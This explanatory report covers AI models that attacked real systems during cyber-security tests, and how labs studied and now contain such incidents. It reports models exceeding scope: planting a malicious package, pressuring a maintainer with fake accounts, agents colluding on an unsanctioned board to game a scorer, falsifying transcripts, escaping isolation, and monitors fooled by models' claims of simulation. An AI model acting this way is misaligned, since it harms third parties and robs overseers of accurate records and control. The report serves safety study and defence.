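Anthropic's first search, of 141,006 test runs, missed the fourth incident. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious.

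In three of the four incidents, the model turned to outside systems after it had failed at the exercise or lost its target. A classical planner can report that a task has no plan, but the research model had no equivalent option, and Opus 4.6's didn't work. Anthropic later replayed the research model's run with an added instruction that it could end the test without a penalty if the environment had failed. The model ended the test every time, within four turns of losing its target. Permission to stop would probably have prevented that incident, even with the internet connection open.

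### Bad input or bad reasoning?

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that runs a model during a test.) On this view, the models had reasoned sensibly from what they had been told. In September, Anthropic changed its assessment. It now thought the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had been reckless. It also regretted inferring the models' beliefs from what they said they believed.

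A tester should become less confident in a false premise as evidence against it builds up. Suppose a tester is 99% sure that the internet it sees is simulated, and then makes five independent observations that are each three times as likely on the real internet as on a simulated one. The odds that the internet is real rise from 1:99 to 3⁵:99, or 243:99, a probability of 71%. Mythos 5 took more than 1,800 actions after it reached the internet, but never ran systematic tests to find out whether the internet was real.

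To see how the evidence looked without the history, Anthropic showed fresh instances of each model single pieces of what it had seen:

| Model | Judged real by fresh instances | Called real during the incident |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 79% | 1% |
| Research model | 66% | 31% |

The figures for the research model cover only the time it spent deliberating about the question. Both models could clearly recognise the evidence. But this experiment can't separate the effects of bad reasoning from those of a bad input, because the fresh instances saw the evidence without the earlier context, which included the false statement about the internet. They were also answering a direct question that nobody had asked during the test.

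Resampling gives a cleaner comparison. It means restarting a model from a chosen point in the record with something changed, to see whether it acts differently. The researchers did this at the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to the PyPI plan. When they added signs that the systems were real, the share of replays in which the model mentioned that they might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead with the plan stayed at about 45%.

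The added signs may not have changed the model's assessment much, so this may be weaker evidence of recklessness than it looks. In a related test, the researchers asked the model afterwards whether its actions might affect real people or systems. It acknowledged that they might in 17% of replays with the added signs and 10% without them, and the uncertainty ranges overlap. When the record included an explicit line that the host was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

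Mythos 5 responded to evidence that the systems were real only when it was unmistakable. A tester should act on much weaker evidence, since even a 10% chance of attacking a stranger's system is a good reason to stop and ask. When the model admitted such a chance and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it took back the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%.

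Opus 4.7 had made a different mistake. It described the company as real in its reasoning, and when questioned, it usually guessed that the organisers had arranged for the company to take part. More evidence that the company was real therefore made no difference, but evidence about permission did:

| Added to the record | Replays that only read pages or data | Replays with more aggressive actions |
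|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48% | 21% |
| A record showing a years-old business | 50% | 17% |
| A notice that access is not permitted | 21% | 2% |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

The percentages would fit 48 replays of each version, which would make the 2% a single replay. When the researchers asked Opus 4.7 who had authorised the attack, it always admitted that it had no permission. But it raised the question in its own reasoning in only 1.5% of replays. The missing scope was probably the most important input, and the model's reasoning error was that it didn't ask about it.

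The July explanation also fits the early version of Opus 4.6 poorly. The model assumed that the machines were part of the exercise, and it never described its surroundings as simulated. However, Anthropic has studied this incident less closely than the others.

In July, Anthropic had also been somewhat reassured by the research model's decision to stop. When the researchers replayed the run from that point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in each further stretch of ten actions, it would have stopped within 200 actions about 68% of the time (1 − 0.945²⁰). If the same reasoning carried over from one stretch to the next, the model might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

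### Incidents without the false statement

A similar failure occurred in a test where the UK's AISI had deliberately given the models internet access. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it ran one challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that nine of those 10 runs were with Mythos 5, which was used in 43 runs overall. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* attributes the remaining actions to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, described by AISI (2026), Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The attempt caused no harm.

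AISI's researchers then recreated the test in a simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) reports that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated people. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies, though Mythos 5 was the most prominent case. A misconfigured connection therefore can't be the whole explanation.

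OpenAI's incident in July had even less to do with false facts. Its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of their ability to write exploits. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used a shared message board that OpenAI hadn't sanctioned, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were unintentionally impossible, and hoped to learn how to trick the program that scored them. They realised that the attack was out of scope and unethical, so a correct description of the scope wouldn't have stopped them.

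Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic has also signed an agreement for METR to investigate Anthropic's four incidents, initially for eight weeks, with access to transcripts and staff. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a separate METR review from October, relied entirely on Anthropic's internal risk report. Anthropic itself ran the experiments on the four incidents described here.

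### Would newer models do the same?

Anthropic built a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the stated scope, and had an automated auditor run it with several models. The researchers counted runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as planting a malicious package, deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system:

| Model | Runs with severe harm |
|---|---|
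| Mythos 5 | 82% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% |
| Opus 5 | 31% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% |

The newer Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 did much better than Mythos 5 but still caused severe harm in almost a third of runs. The table is not a reliable safety ranking, because Opus 4.7 has a fairly low rate even though it had attacked a real company in four runs.

Anthropic is cautious about these percentages. The auditor tried to provoke bad behaviour, and nobody knows how often real work produces an impossible task with unclear limits. More importantly, models that called this environment a simulation were right. Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 caused severe harm only in runs where they said the environment was simulated, and they may have recognised this from messages that sounded as if an LLM had written them.

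Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence even if the model says it is in a simulation. The incidents support this recommendation, because a tester that attacks whenever it thinks its surroundings are fake is safe only if it judges them correctly, and Mythos 5 misjudged them for hours. But the exact rates may reflect the auditor more than what a model would do on a company's network.

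Training may explain part of the error. Many of Anthropic's training tasks are simulations, so its models may learn to assume they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure. Anthropic found no single cause, but it concluded that it was a mistake to train Mythos 5 without some tasks that teach a model to respect limits, for example by accepting that a task is impossible. Staff had found the version without them more usable. A version later trained with more of these tasks averaged about 2.8 on a 1-to-10 scale of biased reasoning, where lower means less biased, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

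### Enforcing the scope

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic describes the rules it now follows and asks of outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards:

- The test runs in an isolated environment, normally with no connection except to the model itself, and the testers check this before every evaluation.
- The testers confirm that the challenge has a solution.
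- The prompt states which targets and actions are in scope, and which are not.
- A monitor with a copy of the scope watches the run, alerts a person and ends the exercise if the model breaks the rules.

The prompt should also phrase limits as instructions instead of claims. "You do not have internet access" becomes false if someone misconfigures a machine, but "You should not access the internet" still applies.

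A classical planner could help with the second rule. If the designers describe the exercise in PDDL and require every target to be in scope, the planner can search for a permitted route to the flag. This would catch an exercise that was impossible from the start, but not one that became impossible later, as the research model's exercise did when its target shut down.

Instructions have a limited effect on Mythos 5. Anthropic replayed records of its runs with a reminder of the scope inserted shortly before a harmful action. When the reminder was the last thing in the record, the model stopped in 90% of replays. When one turn followed the reminder, it stopped in 55%, and when three turns did, in 40%. A rule given at the start might work better, because these reminders came when the model was already pursuing its plan. But the runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so such a rule could be many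 turns back by the time the model considers a harmful action.

A more reliable method is to enforce the scope outside the model, with a gateway that passes traffic only to listed addresses. The gateway works whatever the model concludes about its surroundings. It should use addresses rather than company names, because a similar name led Opus 4.7 to the wrong company. The list matters even more in an authorised test of a live network, where the tester can't be fully isolated from real systems.

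Isolation can also fail, as when OpenAI's models escaped from a closed test environment through a previously unknown flaw. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

### Monitors that believe the model

Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. The new monitors that block actions in real time caught them reliably, but Anthropic had built those monitors after discovering the incidents. The filters on its public models would have blocked all three runs near the start because the instructions described an attack. These filters would also block much authorised testing for the same reason, so testers switch them off.

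Two other monitors had mixed results. One, from Claude Code, checks each action before it happens. The other reviews the record afterwards:

| Incident | Actions the first would block | Result of the later review |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 66% | About 1% of actions flagged, so probably missed |
| Opus 4.7 | 55% | About 50% of actions in the attack flagged |
| Research model | 7% | Caught, because the model had described the harm |

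The later review missed Mythos 5 because it included the model's reasoning, and the monitor accepted the claim there that everything was simulated. When the researchers gave the monitor only the actions and their results, it flagged about 50%. That version would have missed the research model, whose actions and results didn't raise an alarm on their own. A company could run the review with and without the reasoning and investigate if either version flags something.

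A monitor that ignores the reasoning still needs an accurate record of the actions. Wijk and colleagues found that OpenAI's agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated to show a different command from the one that ran, so the monitor should also use network logs from a system the agent can't reach.
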